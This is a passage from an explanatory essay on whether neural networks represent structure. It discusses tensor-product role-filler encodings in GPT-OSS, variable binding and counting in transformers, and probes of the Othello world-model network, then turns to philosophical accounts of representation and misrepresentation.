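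This is much stronger evidence than the full-stop results, because GPT-OSS itself has to work from the replacement vectors. But the researchers wrote the procedure that assigns the roles, and when it labels "clever" as describing the object, it has already done some of the grammatical analysis that the task requires. Cummins's worry about directness applies to this part of the interpretation. Still, the procedure doesn't produce the answers, and its labels would be of little use to GPT-OSS unless the resulting vectors were in a form the model could already use.

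### Moving "clever" from one noun to another

If a vector is a sum of role-filler pairs, it should be possible to change one pair and leave the others alone. In the two-letter example, the vector for CA after W is [4, 2]. The part for A in second place is [1, −1], and the part for B in second place is [2, −2]. Subtracting the first and adding the second gives

[4, 2] − [1, −1] + [2, −2] = [5, 1],

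which is the vector for CB. The edit changes both numbers in the vector but only one letter in the pair.

McCoy and colleagues made edits of this kind in GPT-OSS, using parts from their equation. If the input is "The clever doctor helped the lawyer", they can subtract the part for "clever" describing the subject and add the part for "clever" describing the object. GPT-OSS should then respond as if it had read "The doctor helped the clever lawyer". According to the equation, later tokens also carry information about "clever", so the researchers had to edit those tokens' vectors too, in every layer. They tried each kind of edit on 100 examples.

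| Edit to the representation of the input | Edits that had the intended effect |
|---|---|
| Change a number, as from −2 + 3 × −4 to −2 + 8 × −4 | 97.8% |
| Swap two numbers in a sum | 97.8% |
| Change which function a program runs | 95% |
| Move a letter from one list to another in a program | 95.0% |
| Move an adjective from the object to the subject | 98.0% |
| Move a phrase such as "near the actor" from the object to the subject | 89.2% |
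| Move a clause such as "who helped the spy" from the object to the subject | 95.8% |

The average across all 31 kinds of edit was 90.3%, so some of the others worked less well. Editing only a word's own vectors still worked almost as well for changing the word, but much less often for moving it to a new role. GPT-OSS seems to store a word's identity mainly at that word's own token and to spread information about structure over many tokens.

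An edit that moves "clever" might change its grammatical role or merely its place in the word order. McCoy and colleagues separated the two with pairs of sentences such as these:

- "The dancer behind the popular tutor recognizes the librarian."
- "The dancer recognizes the popular tutor behind the librarian."

In both sentences, moving "popular" to the last noun takes it from fifth to eighth place. But in the first sentence it then describes the object of the verb, while in the second it moves from describing the object into a phrase attached to the object. If the edits changed only word order, an edit made for one sentence should also work on the other. With sentences like these, the matching edits worked at least 94% of the time and the swapped edits almost never did.

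The result was less clear for sentences with clauses such as "who the professor stops". In the worst case, swapped edits worked 39% of the time in one direction and 61% in the other, compared with 98% to 100% for the matching edits. Grammatical role clearly makes a difference, but in some sentences much of the effect comes from word order.

### Combinations left out of the fitting

The equation can fit perfectly even if a network uses the wasteful method described earlier, in which "cats" as subject and "cats" as object have unrelated vectors. If the filler and role vectors are long enough, the equation can store a separate vector for each combination of filler and role. McCoy and colleagues confirmed this with two artificial encoders whose structure they knew. The equation fitted both the encoder that used real tensor products and the one that assigned a random vector to each combination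 of letter and position.

When the researchers left some combinations out of the fitting, the equation predicted the missing vectors well for the tensor-product encoder but failed completely for the random one. For example, the fitting data might include no list with C in third place, though it would include lists with C elsewhere and lists with other letters in third place. The equation then has to predict the missing vector from the effects of C and third place in other combinations.

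McCoy and colleagues used the same test on the trained networks. For comparison, they calculated the best score possible if fillers and roles didn't combine systematically. If a list has three unseen combinations, a network could place all the other letters correctly and then guess how to arrange the last three. There are 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 arrangements, so it would be right one time in six. The chance is 1/n! for n unseen combinations.

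Most of the networks did far better than this once several combinations were new. Among the letter networks, the only exception was the ordinary transformer trained to interleave lists. The results for full stops were also well above chance in all seven language models, except in the first layer of some. GPT-OSS did well on every task except arithmetic. In trials used to tune the method, with two unseen combinations, the score for arithmetic was 43%, below the 50% expected from guessing. It was 94% for syllogisms and close to 100% for the other four tasks.

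The test depends on a setting in the fitting program that penalizes it for using more dimensions than it needs. In tuning trials on three language models, with five unseen combinations, the equation scored 0% without the penalty and between 86% and 90% with it. If the networks' vectors for "cats" as subject and "cats" as object were unrelated, no penalty could have made the equation predict one from the other, so the higher scores don't mean that the penalty created the structure.

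However, the researchers left these combinations out only when fitting the equation. The networks' training data may have included them. A network may still fail to handle a word in a position where it never appeared during training. McCoy and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Kim and Linzen, in which networks trained on sentences with "hedgehog" only as a subject often made mistakes when it appeared as an object. McCoy and colleagues suggest that training may produce systematic vectors only for combinations that occur in the training data. If so, these networks have systematic representations without the general ability that Fodor and Pylyshyn wanted to explain.

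### What a good fit leaves open

The experimenter has to propose the roles, because the method can't discover them. An earlier version, which Soulos and three of the same colleagues published in 2020, lets a program find the roles. McCoy and colleagues chose not to use it, since they wanted to know how networks store structure when people already have a good idea of what that structure is. A simple symbolic program could also solve all their tasks exactly. The results are less informative about ordinary conversation, where the relevant roles are often unclear.

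An equation that fits a network well may also contain more structure than the network does. Suppose a network records only each letter's position from the left. An equation with positions from both ends would still fit perfectly, because it could give the same vector to all roles that share a position from the left. McCoy and colleagues therefore claim that the networks have some tensor-product structure, but don't claim to know exactly which roles the networks use. Several rival schemes for combining fillers and roles are special cases of their equation, so a good fit doesn't distinguish among them.

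They also don't claim that a network calculates tensor products. They compare their work to describing the structure of a finished feather, not finding out how feathers grow. In Cummins's terms, they have found a way to interpret the network's states but haven't given the descriptive analysis of how the network gets from one state to the next.

The study doesn't report fitting the equation to an untrained language model, the control that revealed the problem with Sutter and colleagues' translations. This control seems less important here, because an untrained model couldn't do the tasks that GPT-OSS could still do with replaced vectors. It would still be useful for the full stops, where a separate trained network read the vectors.

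### Are the parts really there?

Long before these results, Fodor and McLaughlin argued in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity* (1991, first published in 1990) that tensor products could not explain systematic thought even if a network used them. They based their objection on a difference between vectors and classical symbols. Anyone who writes "John loves Mary" also writes "John". The name is physically part of the sentence, so a process that handles the sentence can respond to the name.

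Tensor products don't have parts in this sense. When the two units in our example hold [4, 2], we can calculate that this is C in first place, [3, 3], plus A in second place, [1, −1]. But the network contains only the activations 4 and 2, not [3, 3] or [1, −1]. We could equally well split [4, 2] into [2, 2], which is B in first place, and [2, 0], which isn't a letter in either place. According to Fodor and McLaughlin, a constituent that exists only in the theorist's calculation can't cause anything, so it can't explain why the network behaves systematically. But if the constituents were physically present, the network would be implementing a classical system.

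Smolensky accepts much of this. In *Symbolic functions from neural computation* (2012), he says that networks compute symbolic functions, "but not by symbolic computation", since their operations apply to individual activations rather than to the patterns that have meaning. He proves that multiplying by a single matrix can carry out any of a certain class of operations on tree-like structures, such as taking a structure apart and reassembling the pieces in a new order.

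Reversing a pair of letters shows how this could work. A symbolic program would take out the two letters and put them back in the opposite order. With the vectors in the table, a network can reverse the pair by changing the sign of the second number, which turns [4, 2], the vector for CA, into [4, −2], the vector for AC. This works for every pair, including pairs the network wasn't trained on. The network never handles C or A separately, but we need to mention the letters and their roles to explain why changing the sign reverses every pair.

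This reply alone gives the constituents no causal role. But a constituent can have its own effect even if it isn't stored separately. When two notes sound together, the air at any point has only one pressure at any moment, yet a tuning fork will respond to one note and not the other. Similarly, suppose a unit in the next layer multiplies the first number in our vector by 0.5 and the second by −0.5. Its total is 1 for CA and for BA, and 2 for CB, so it responds only to the second letter. This also explains what is wrong with the alternative way of splitting [4, 2]. Nothing later in the network has to respond to [2, 0] as a separate part, whereas this unit does pick out the second letter.

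The edits to GPT-OSS are evidence that something like this happens in a real language model. Changing one role-filler pair usually changed the model's answer as one would expect if that pair had been different in the input. The constituents are therefore causes, on the widespread view that causes are things we can change in order to change their effects. Fodor and McLaughlin could reply that the edits changed activations, and that "moving the adjective" is only our description of the change. But the same objection would apply to classical computers, which physically operate by changing voltages, and where "moving a symbol" is also only our description of those changes.

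In *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity (Continued)*, Fodor (1997) remained unconvinced by a version of the theory in which vectors encode classical trees. The encoding does still differ from classical symbols. A digit keeps its shape wherever it stands in a numeral, but in our example A is [1, 1] in first place and [1, −1] in second place, and these vectors are at right angles. The vector they share appears in the equation but needn't appear among the activations. The classical definition of a symbol requires a single vehicle that is used again in each position, and the network may not have one for A.

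This matters more if the claim is that networks contain classical symbols in the full sense than if we want classical symbols only because they make behaviour systematic. A reusable symbol provides a regular connection between A in one place and A in another, and the tests on unseen combinations are evidence that the networks' vectors have such a connection. *Connectionist Languages of Thought* argues that Fodor and Pylyshyn's conclusion survives counterexamples like Smolensky's, even though their original argument for it fails.

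McCoy and colleagues, who include Smolensky, reject both the view that networks make symbols unnecessary and the view that successful networks simply implement a symbol system. They favour "limitivism", Smolensky's 1988 view that networks only approximate symbol systems. They note that their edits worked about 90% of the time, whereas a true symbol system would have responded correctly every time. But some edits may have failed only because the researchers chose slightly wrong roles or because the equation didn't fit well enough. A failure supports limitivism only if the model really treats that combination of word and role differently from others.

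Deciding that would require finding the parts of the model that read the roles and following what they do with each filler, which McCoy and colleagues leave for future work. Their evidence shows that the networks' vectors combine fillers and roles in a regular way, but the classical definition also requires the network to process each symbol according to its place in the structure.

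## A transformer that keeps track of variables

A computer that runs the instruction b = a copies the value of a into b. It does this the same way whether the value is 3 or 7, because the instruction specifies only where to find the value. A classical symbol system needs operations like this as well as structures made of reusable parts. These operations depend on *variable binding*, the linking of a variable to a value.

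The psychologist Gary Marcus argued in *The Algebraic Mind* (2001) that the standard neural networks of the time lacked operations over variables. For example, suppose a network with four input units and four output units learns to copy binary numbers from examples that are all even, such as 0110. Rumelhart and McClelland's learning rule changes only the weights from active units. The last input unit is never active, so its weights don't change, while the last output unit learns to stay off. Given 0111, the network will probably answer 0110, because it has learned a separate association for each digit rather than one operation that works on any digit.

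Some critics accepted that a network could in principle behave systematically but thought it would then merely be implementing a classical system, as Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025) explain in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?* This is one side of Fodor and Pylyshyn's dilemma. Wu and colleagues trained a transformer on a task that requires variable binding and examined how it learned the task.

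### Following a chain of assignments

The transformer reads short programs, each with 16 lines that assign a number or another letter to a letter, followed by a query. If the program contains the lines b = 8, q = b and z = q, and the query asks for z, the answer is 8. Finding it takes three steps, from z to q, from q to b, and from b to 8. These chains are one to four steps long. Other lines form chains that lead elsewhere or branch off from the right one, so a model can't just look for the only number in the program.

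The transformer has 12 layers and about 38 million weights, and Wu and colleagues trained it on 450,000 programs. For the first 800 training steps it learned little more than that the answer is a digit, and it was right about 12% of the time. Accuracy then jumped to 56% as the model learned to answer with the number on the first or second line. These shortcuts often work because long chains tend to start near the top of a program. At this stage the model got over 90% of programs right when the answer was on line 1, and about 65% when it was on line 2. Some time after step 14,000, accuracy rose sharply again. By the end of training it was above 99.9% on new programs, whatever the length of the chain.

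### The path of one number

Each attention layer in a transformer contains several *attention heads*, which work in parallel. A head takes information from the vectors of some earlier tokens and adds it to the vector of a later one. Information about a number on one line can reach another line only through these heads.

To follow a number through the network, Wu and colleagues made a copy of each program that differed only in the number at the start of the chain, such as b = 3 instead of b = 8. They then used interchange interventions to move one vector at a time from the copy to the original. If the answer changed from 8 to 3, that vector was carrying the number. In the example above, the vectors that mattered were those at the right-hand side of each line in the chain and at the query. Together with tests of individual heads across many programs, this suggests the following route:

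1. The vector at the "8" in b = 8 holds the number.
2. Heads in layers 6 and 7 copy the number to the "b" in q = b.
3. Heads in layers 7 to 9 copy it to the "q" in z = q, and then to the "z" in the query.
4. Heads in layer 11 copy it to the colon after the "z", where the model gives its answer.

One head in layer 8 takes part in both copying steps in the third stage. This suggests that the network has a partly general copying operation rather than a separate one for each step.

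The network also stores names and numbers separately. Wu and colleagues trained simple probes to read the number or the variable's name from the vectors that enter layer 6. The number probe relied on 10 directions in activation space and the name probe on 26. Swapping only the number directions between two programs had the predicted effect 92.17% of the time, and swapping only the name directions did so 87.08% of the time. The probes learned to recognise names and numbers, not to produce the right answers, so this match is less likely to be trivial than those Sutter and colleagues found in untrained models.

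The second-line shortcut faded, but the trained model still uses the first-line shortcut. When the answer is on line 1 and the chain has more than one step, the model's earliest layers send the number directly to the end of the program. Wu and colleagues conclude that the general mechanism builds on the earlier shortcuts and overrides them when necessary, but their evidence supports this only for the first-line shortcut.

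Their account is also incomplete for the longest chains. In four-step programs, the interventions could not trace the number past the second line of the chain, although the model still answered correctly. It may spread the number over several tokens, so that changing one of them has little effect.

### Heads that treat words as A and B

Every letter and digit in these programs was common in the training data. In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) tested a more abstract kind of variable in Llama3-70B, a language model from Meta. They gave it patterns of arbitrary words to complete, such as "lamp chair lamp", "river stone river" and "cloud key". The first two follow the rule ABA, so the missing word is "cloud". Under the rule ABB, it would be "key". Llama3-70B completed 95% of the patterns correctly. Marcus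 and three colleagues had used such patterns in a 1999 study of seven-month-old infants.

Yang and colleagues identified three groups of attention heads that do this:

- *Symbol abstraction heads*, in early layers, compare the third word of each example with the two before it. They represent "lamp" as an A because it matches the first word.
- *Symbolic induction heads*, in middle layers, use the completed examples to predict that the next item is also an A.
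- *Retrieval heads*, in late layers, find the word that is the A in the unfinished example, which is "cloud".

To check that the first two groups deal with A and B rather than particular words, Yang and colleagues used pairs of prompts like this one:

| Prompt | First example | Second example | Unfinished example | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABA | lamp chair lamp | river stone river | cloud key | cloud |
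| ABB | chair lamp lamp | stone river river | key cloud | cloud |

Both answers are "cloud". But if a head's output represents the role B, moving that output from the second prompt into the first should make "key" more likely, even though neither prompt's answer is "key". Moving the outputs of some heads had this effect, in the layers and at the positions that the three-stage account predicts. Removing the most important heads from any of the three groups quickly reduced the probability of the correct answer to zero. Removing the least important heads from the same layers had the same result only when almost all of them were gone.

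The roles were not perfectly abstract, however, because the outputs of the first two groups also contained some information about the particular words. Yang and colleagues therefore call the mechanism approximate, and suggest that this could explain why language models, like people, reason better about some subjects than others.

### Does the architecture matter?

Transformers have some features that might help them track variables, such as a built-in way to compare tokens. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained small networks on the same two rules to test whether these features are necessary. Their transformers developed symbol abstraction heads but not the other two groups. They kept the two words of the unfinished example in different parts of one vector, and rotated the vector to move the right word into the part that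 determines the output. So two networks can apply the same rule through different internal steps.

Li and Webb measured how often they could make a network follow the other rule by changing its activations at the third word. They added the average difference between its activations for ABB and ABA. With a vocabulary of 100 tokens, this worked only 5% of the time, although the network solved new problems correctly. With 500 or more tokens, it worked almost every time. Training on ten rules instead of two raised the success rate for 100 tokens to 95%. Varied training data seems to make shortcuts based on particular tokens less useful.

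Most surprisingly, the intervention worked 100% of the time in all five multilayer perceptrons (plain layered networks without attention) that Li and Webb trained with a vocabulary of 10,000. In another test, each token appeared in only one role, A or B, during training and in the other role afterwards. Networks with 100 tokens failed, but networks with 10,000 answered correctly, with or without attention. These results count against a broad claim that plain networks can't learn operations over variables. They don't contradict the copying example, because a token here has the same input vector wherever it appears, whereas the last binary digit in that example had its own unit, which was never active in training.

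The intervention is weaker evidence for variables. In a task with two rules, the third word is an A exactly when the rule is ABA. A network that represented only which rule applies would therefore pass the test without representing any word as an A or a B. Li and Webb acknowledge they don't know how the plain networks implement the rule.

### Counting up and down

James McClelland, who helped build the past-tense network, has also looked for variables in networks that count. In *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks*, Grant, Goodman and McClelland (2025) trained networks to read between 1 and 20 tokens and then produce the same number of response tokens, using data in which no token stands for the number itself.

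A program could produce as many responses as there are input tokens by counting up during the input and down during the response, stopping at zero. It could also keep two separate counts and stop when they are equal. After five input tokens and two responses, the first program holds 3, and the second holds 5 and 2. Grant and colleagues looked for these variables by rotating the activation space and swapping parts of it between runs. If they replace a count of 3 with a count of 1, the network should produce one more response and then stop.

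In recurrent networks that used different tokens for the input and the response, the single count fitted best. But the swaps failed more often when the numbers were large or far apart. With a variable in a computer program, replacing 3 with 15 is no harder than replacing 3 with 4. People show a pattern similar to the networks' in many tasks with numbers. Grant and colleagues call the networks' variables "graded", but note that the networks also had more practice with small numbers.

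The fit was much worse in one type of recurrent network when the input and response tokens were the same. Neither program matched well with rotations, but both matched more than 95% of the time with more flexible linear translations. Both may have matched because the single count is the difference between the two separate counts, so a linear translation can turn one description into the other. The high score therefore shows that an experimenter can control the network, but not which program the network follows.

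Small transformers, by contrast, don't seem to store a running count. Grant and colleagues replaced the vector at the latest token, after the first layer, with one from a different sequence. If the vector held a running count, the model should have continued from the new count. Instead, it behaved as before about 96% of the time. The transformers seem to recompute the answer at each step, roughly by adding 1 for every input token and subtracting 1 for every response. Grant and colleagues prove that a transformer needs another attention layer each time it updates a running total, so one with two layers couldn't count to 20 that way. A transformer and a recurrent network can therefore give identical answers even though only the recurrent network stores a count.

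### Where binding breaks down

Language models also have to bind things in ordinary text. Given "Pete loves jam and Ann loves pie", a model has to link Ann with pie to answer a question about her. *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (Feng and Steinhardt, 2023) found that models do this with identifiers called *binding vectors*. The model marks "Ann" and "pie" with one identifier, and "Pete" and "jam" with another. These identifiers lie in a continuous space, and a vector between two of them often works as an identifier too. Models easily confuse identifiers that are close together, whereas a computer is no more likely to mistake memory address 12 for 13 than for 400.

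Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, found similar confusion in longer lists. Earlier research suggested that models find the answer by its place in the list. To test this, Gur-Arieh and colleagues took a vector from the end of one prompt and inserted it into another. The original prompt says that Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and asks what Tim loves. The other says that Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and asks what Ann loves. The model's answer after the swap depends on what the vector contains.

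| Information in the inserted vector | Answer to the original prompt |
|---|---|
| The place of the right pair, which is second | Jam |
| The name in the question, which is Ann | Ale |
| A pointer to the answer itself, which is pie | Pie |
| Nothing that affects the answer | Tea |

The researchers found all three kinds of information in nine models. In lists of 20 groups, a group's place in the list determined the answer near the beginning and end, but accounted for only about 20% of one model's answers in the middle. Many of that model's other answers came from groups near the right one. Names and direct pointers mattered more in the middle, apparently making up for the imprecise position information. A combination of the three predicted the models' output probabilities with 95% agreement.

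Networks sometimes answer wrongly even though they still contain the right binding. In *Legible Failures*, Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026) gave 16 models lists of eight pairs, followed by random tokens and a question about one pair. They then trained a probe to read the answer from each model's activations. When a model answered wrongly, the probe found the right answer a median of 29% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing among the eight. Pushing the activations towards the probe's answer raised accuracy by an average of 17 percentage points in eight models, but it also made 3% to 36% of the answers that had been right wrong. In these cases the binding is at least partly there, and the failure lies in the operation that should use it. But for most wrong answers, the probe couldn't recover the binding.

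### Symbol manipulation or an approximation?

On an implementationist reading, these networks have learned to run symbolic programs. Some of the evidence is of the kind Pinker and Prince asked for. Wu and colleagues matched vectors with the steps of a chain and saw the mechanism for short chains appear before the one for longer chains. Yang and colleagues disabled rule-following by removing particular heads. They regard their results as partly vindicating Fodor and Pylyshyn, but as evidence against Marcus's view that symbol processing has to be built in. An implementationist can treat the remaining errors as limits of the hardware, since a computer with unreliable memory still runs a program and people who understand a rule still make slips.

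On a subsymbolic reading, the program is only an approximate description of what the vectors do. The best evidence is the pattern of errors. A program that looks up the ninth item would not be expected to return the eighth more often than the fifteenth, but a network that represents places with overlapping vectors would. Counts that are harder to swap when they are further apart are evidence of the same kind. Grant and colleagues accept that symbolic rules are often useful for understanding a network but warn against treating them as the complete story. *Symbols, neural networks, and mathematical intelligence* makes a related argument about people, describing symbol systems such as equations and programs as external tools that people and networks learn to imitate internally only with effort and only approximately. Wu and colleagues' transformer fits this description well, since it was trained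 entirely on programs.

Part of the disagreement comes from different uses of the word "variable". In the assignment task, a variable is a name with a value attached. In the ABA task, it is a role that any word can fill. The count in a recurrent network is a quantity that goes up and down, and the network doesn't bind anything to it. In research on causal abstraction, "variable" can mean any changing quantity in a proposed algorithm, so finding one doesn't show that a network has symbols.

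The assignment network has the best claim to manipulating symbols in the classical sense, at least for chains of up to three steps. It separates names from values, and it copies a value along a route that depends on how the lines are connected and is the same for all ten digits. But it uses later layers for later steps, so with only 12 layers it can't follow a chain of unlimited length one step at a time, as a computer can by repeating one lookup instruction.

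For language models that handle long lists, the subsymbolic reading fits better. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found the same mixture of mechanisms in models with 2 billion to 72 billion weights. If the errors came only from too little capacity, we might expect the larger models to settle on one exact method of lookup.

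## The Othello network and what counts as representing a board

The programs given to Wu and colleagues' transformer contained every name and number it had to track. A written record of a board game, by contrast, lists the moves without showing the board. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a transformer on such records and looked for a representation of the board inside it.

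In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares, four of which have discs on them from the start. A move is legal only if the new disc traps at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another disc of the player's colour. The trapped discs then change colour. A disc can change colour many times, so the move that placed it doesn't determine its current colour.

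The network has eight layers and receives each move as one of 60 arbitrary labels, such as A4, with no information about which squares are neighbours. Li and colleagues trained one copy on 20 million games of random legal moves and another on about 140,000 championship games, both to predict the next move, not to win. On new games, the first copy's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time and the championship copy's 5.17%, compared with 93.29% for an untrained network. To check for memorisation, the researchers trained another copy without any games that began with C5, one of the four possible first moves. Its error rate was still only 0.02%.

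### Black and white, or mine and yours

Li and colleagues trained probes to read from the activations whether each square was empty, black or white. Linear probes, which only take weighted sums, got more than 20% of squares wrong in every layer. Probes with a hidden layer got only 1.7% wrong in the best layer. On an untrained network these probes still got about 25% wrong, so they passed the control that Sutter and colleagues' translations failed. Li and colleagues concluded that the network represents the board, but not linearly.

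Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that a linear probe works very well with different labels. They labelled each disc "mine" if it belonged to the player whose turn it was and "yours" otherwise, so a black disc is "mine" on black's turn and "yours" on white's.

| Probe | Labels | Squares read correctly in the best layer |
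|---|---|---|
| Linear | Black, white, empty | 75.0% |
| With a hidden layer | Black, white, empty | 98.7% |
| Linear | Mine, yours, empty | 99.6% |

For an occupied square, let m be 1 if the disc is "mine" and −1 if it is "yours", and let t be 1 on black's turn and −1 on white's. The disc is black when m × t is 1 and white when it is −1. If the network stores m and t separately, a linear probe can read either one, but it can't read the disc's color from them because no weighted sum of m and t gives their product. A probe with a hidden layer can calculate that product.

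The 75% is also about what we would expect from a probe that distinguished occupied squares from empty ones but assigned colours at random. About 53% of squares are empty, and the probe would label those correctly along with half of the remaining 47%, for a total of about 76%.

So the first linear probes failed because they used the wrong labels for this network. A spectator would describe the board in terms of black and white, but the rules of Othello treat the two players alike, and a network can predict moves for both without separating the colours. The flexible probe hid the problem by doing the multiplication itself, the sort of indirect interpretation Cummins wanted to exclude. Nanda and colleagues warn of "projecting our preconceptions" onto a network. They imagine a model of gravity with a unit whose value is the square of the distance between two objects. We could call this a non-linear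 representation of distance, or a linear representation of distance squared, the quantity that Newton's law uses.

The network's attention heads fit the new labels. Some take information only from the current player's earlier moves and others only from the opponent's, so each of these heads switches between black's moves and white's every turn.

### Changing the board

Both groups then edited the board. Li and colleagues adjusted the activations until their probe read one square differently, and let the network continue. Nanda and colleagues simply added the probe's direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty" to the activations in each layer. If the edited board had ten legal moves, for example, the researchers took the network's top ten predictions and counted the illegal moves among them and the legal moves missing from them.

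| Edit | Average errors if the edit has no effect | Average errors after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues: change one square, giving a position that legal play can reach | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| The same, giving a position that legal play can't reach | 2.59 | 0.06 |
| Nanda and colleagues: change the owner of a disc | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Nanda and colleagues: remove a disc | 2.73 | 0.02 |

The unreachable positions are the most persuasive case because no game in the training data could have led to them, so the network can't have memorized which moves usually follow. The edits' success is also unlikely to be a trivial result of how the probes were trained, because the researchers trained them to read boards, not to produce legal moves.

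### How much of a board?

These experiments show that the network has and uses information about individual squares, but not that it works out the whole board before finding legal moves. Nanda and colleagues found that it often doesn't. From about the thirtieth move on, the right set of legal moves often appears in an earlier layer than the complete board. Late in the game, when most empty squares are legal moves, the network may use shortcuts, such as checking whether an empty square has "mine" discs around it. Edits to late positions still reduced the average number of errors from 1.99 to 0.11, which shows that the network also uses the board at that stage.

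Othello networks may also use shortcuts earlier, when they compute the board from the moves. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that the "mine" and "yours" probe works even on a network with a single layer. One layer can't replay a game move by move, so its information about the board probably comes from a cruder method. A 2024 analysis by jylin04 and others describes the larger network's calculations as a "bag of heuristics", the phrase Nikankin and colleagues used for arithmetic in language models.

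Another way to look for a board is to check whether the network treats two move sequences alike when they lead to the same board, since the same continuations are then legal. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024) tests this by sampling two such sequences and looking for a continuation that the network accepts after one but not the other. If there is one, the network fails the test for that board.

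Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, extended the idea to learning. They gave every board a random label, 0 or 1, trained a network further on a small number of labelled games, and examined its answers for other games. They repeated this with many random labellings. A network that relies on the board should give the same answer for two games that reach the same board, and should often give different answers for different boards. Each property gets a score, where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. The test requires only that we can tell when two boards are the same, so it doesn't depend on whether the network stores "black" or "mine".

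| Transformer | Same board, same answer | Different boards, different answers |
|---|---|---|
| Already trained on Othello | 0.703 | 0.624 |
| Starting from random weights | 0.708 | 0.843 |

Learning Othello first didn't help the transformer on either score. In four other kinds of network, it raised the first score and lowered the second.

Vafa and colleagues suspected that the networks were grouping boards that have the same legal next moves. The networks did confuse such boards more often than boards with different legal moves. When they trained one network to output the whole board, it often got some squares wrong, but the board it produced frequently had exactly the right legal moves.

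They found a more extreme case in astronomy. A transformer trained on 10 million simulated solar systems predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly. They then trained it to predict the gravitational force on each planet and searched for a formula that fitted its answers. Newton's law makes the force proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between them. The search returned a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and some of the formulas left out distance. For a model that received the true masses, positions and velocities, the search returned Newton's law every time.

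The Othello result is weaker evidence against the board interpretation. Because the labels are random, two boards that differ in one square are as likely to have different labels as the same label. A network that stores each square separately will have similar vectors for these boards, so it will tend to give them the same label even if it represents every square correctly. This doesn't explain the first score, because the network should label a given board the same way every time. But activations also depend on the route to a position, such as which discs the last move flipped, and further training could pick up on that. Vafa and colleagues' networks were also less accurate, with a legal move as their top prediction only about 90% of the time.

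The probe results are less impressive for whole boards than for single squares. If a probe classifies 99.6% of squares correctly and its errors are independent, it will get all 64 squares right on only about 77% of boards.

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, reached a more favourable conclusion. They trained seven language models, including GPT-2, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, on the same two collections of games. When trained on all the random games, every model had an error rate below 0.1%, but the rates rose to between 2.8% and 6.2% when the models had to produce two moves in a row. Yuan and Søgaard then looked for a linear map from one model's activation vectors to another's, rather than using probes. The vectors matched closely, which the researchers regard as stronger evidence for a board than the earlier probes. I don't find it stronger, because they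 compared the models' final layers. The models compute their predictions directly from those vectors, so models that all predict legal moves should have similar ones whether or not they use a board to work out the moves.

### Harding's three conditions

Whether this amounts to representing a board depends on what representation requires. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, sets three conditions for saying that a pattern of activations represents a property of the input.

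1. *Information*: the pattern carries information about the property.
2. *Use*: the system uses this information to perform its task.
3. *Misrepresentation*: the pattern could, at least in principle, misrepresent the property for some input.

Harding takes the conditions from views common among philosophers of cognitive science, including Shea's, and presents them as building blocks for a theory rather than a complete definition.

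The Othello network meets the first condition for individual squares, although the probes become less accurate late in the game. It also meets the second, because editing a square changes the predicted moves in the right way. But if changing a disc wouldn't affect which moves are legal, this test can't show whether the network uses the information about that disc.

Harding includes the third condition because representations should help explain failures. Suppose a language model wrongly judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical. One possible explanation is that the model represents "waltzes" as a verb, which makes sense only if a representation can be wrong. *Representation in large language models* (2025) leaves out this condition on the ground that neither representation nor misrepresentation explains anything by itself.

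The edits seem to satisfy the third condition easily. After an edit, the pattern for "mine" is present although the square holds an opponent's disc, and the network predicts moves that are illegal in the real game. But this is a mistake about the real board only if the pattern was already about the real board.

### What makes a state wrong

Suppose that in a few unusual positions the network's pattern for "F5 is mine" appears even though F5 holds an opponent's disc. We would like to say that the pattern means "mine" and is wrong in these positions. But we could also say that it means "mine, or yours in one of the unusual positions" and is never wrong.

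Philosophers call this the *disjunction problem*. *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, a dialogue between a philosopher and an AI researcher, gives the example of someone who sees a cow at night and mistakes it for a horse. If a mental state means whatever it correlates with, this person's "horse" state means "horse, or cow at night", so the person has made no mistake.

A better probe can't solve the problem, because the longer content matches the activations more closely than the ordinary one. Theories that identify content with information therefore have trouble with error. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024), which uses the Othello network as a case study for such theories, notes that in the philosopher Fred Dretske's sense, a state can carry the information that something is so only if it *is* so. If representing meant carrying information in this sense, no representation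 could be false. Statistical notions of information allow exceptions, but they don't determine which cases are the exceptions.

One solution is Millikan's appeal to history, which also allows for error. A stopped heart still has the function of pumping blood, because pumping helped earlier animals with hearts survive, but it is failing to perform that function. Similarly, training kept the "F5 is mine" pattern because it improved predictions when F5 really was "mine". In the unusual positions, the pattern makes predictions worse, so those cases are failures.

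This gives a standard of error that doesn't depend on an observer's judgment, but the standard is only as fine as the training task allows. Training corrected the network through its predicted moves, so it did little to make the network distinguish boards with the same legal moves. On this view the pattern's content may be closer to "whatever about F5 matters for the next move" than to "F5 is mine". It is also unclear which board the network could be wrong about, since nobody played the 20 million random games and the only boards involved were states of the program that generated them. A historical theory can accept those states as what the network represents, because the moves in the records did depend on them.

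Another solution is to look at what happens next. A reader of the dialogue suggests that someone who takes a cow for a horse is wrong because they expect to see a horse when they point a torch at it. In the Othello network, later layers respond to the "F5 is mine" pattern by favouring moves that would be legal if F5 were "mine", even in the unusual positions. This counts strongly against the longer content, because nothing later in the network treats "yours in an unusual position" as a separate possibility. But an illegal prediction is a mistake only because the task was to predict legal moves, and the training, or the people who set it up, determined that task. So this solution depends partly on the first.

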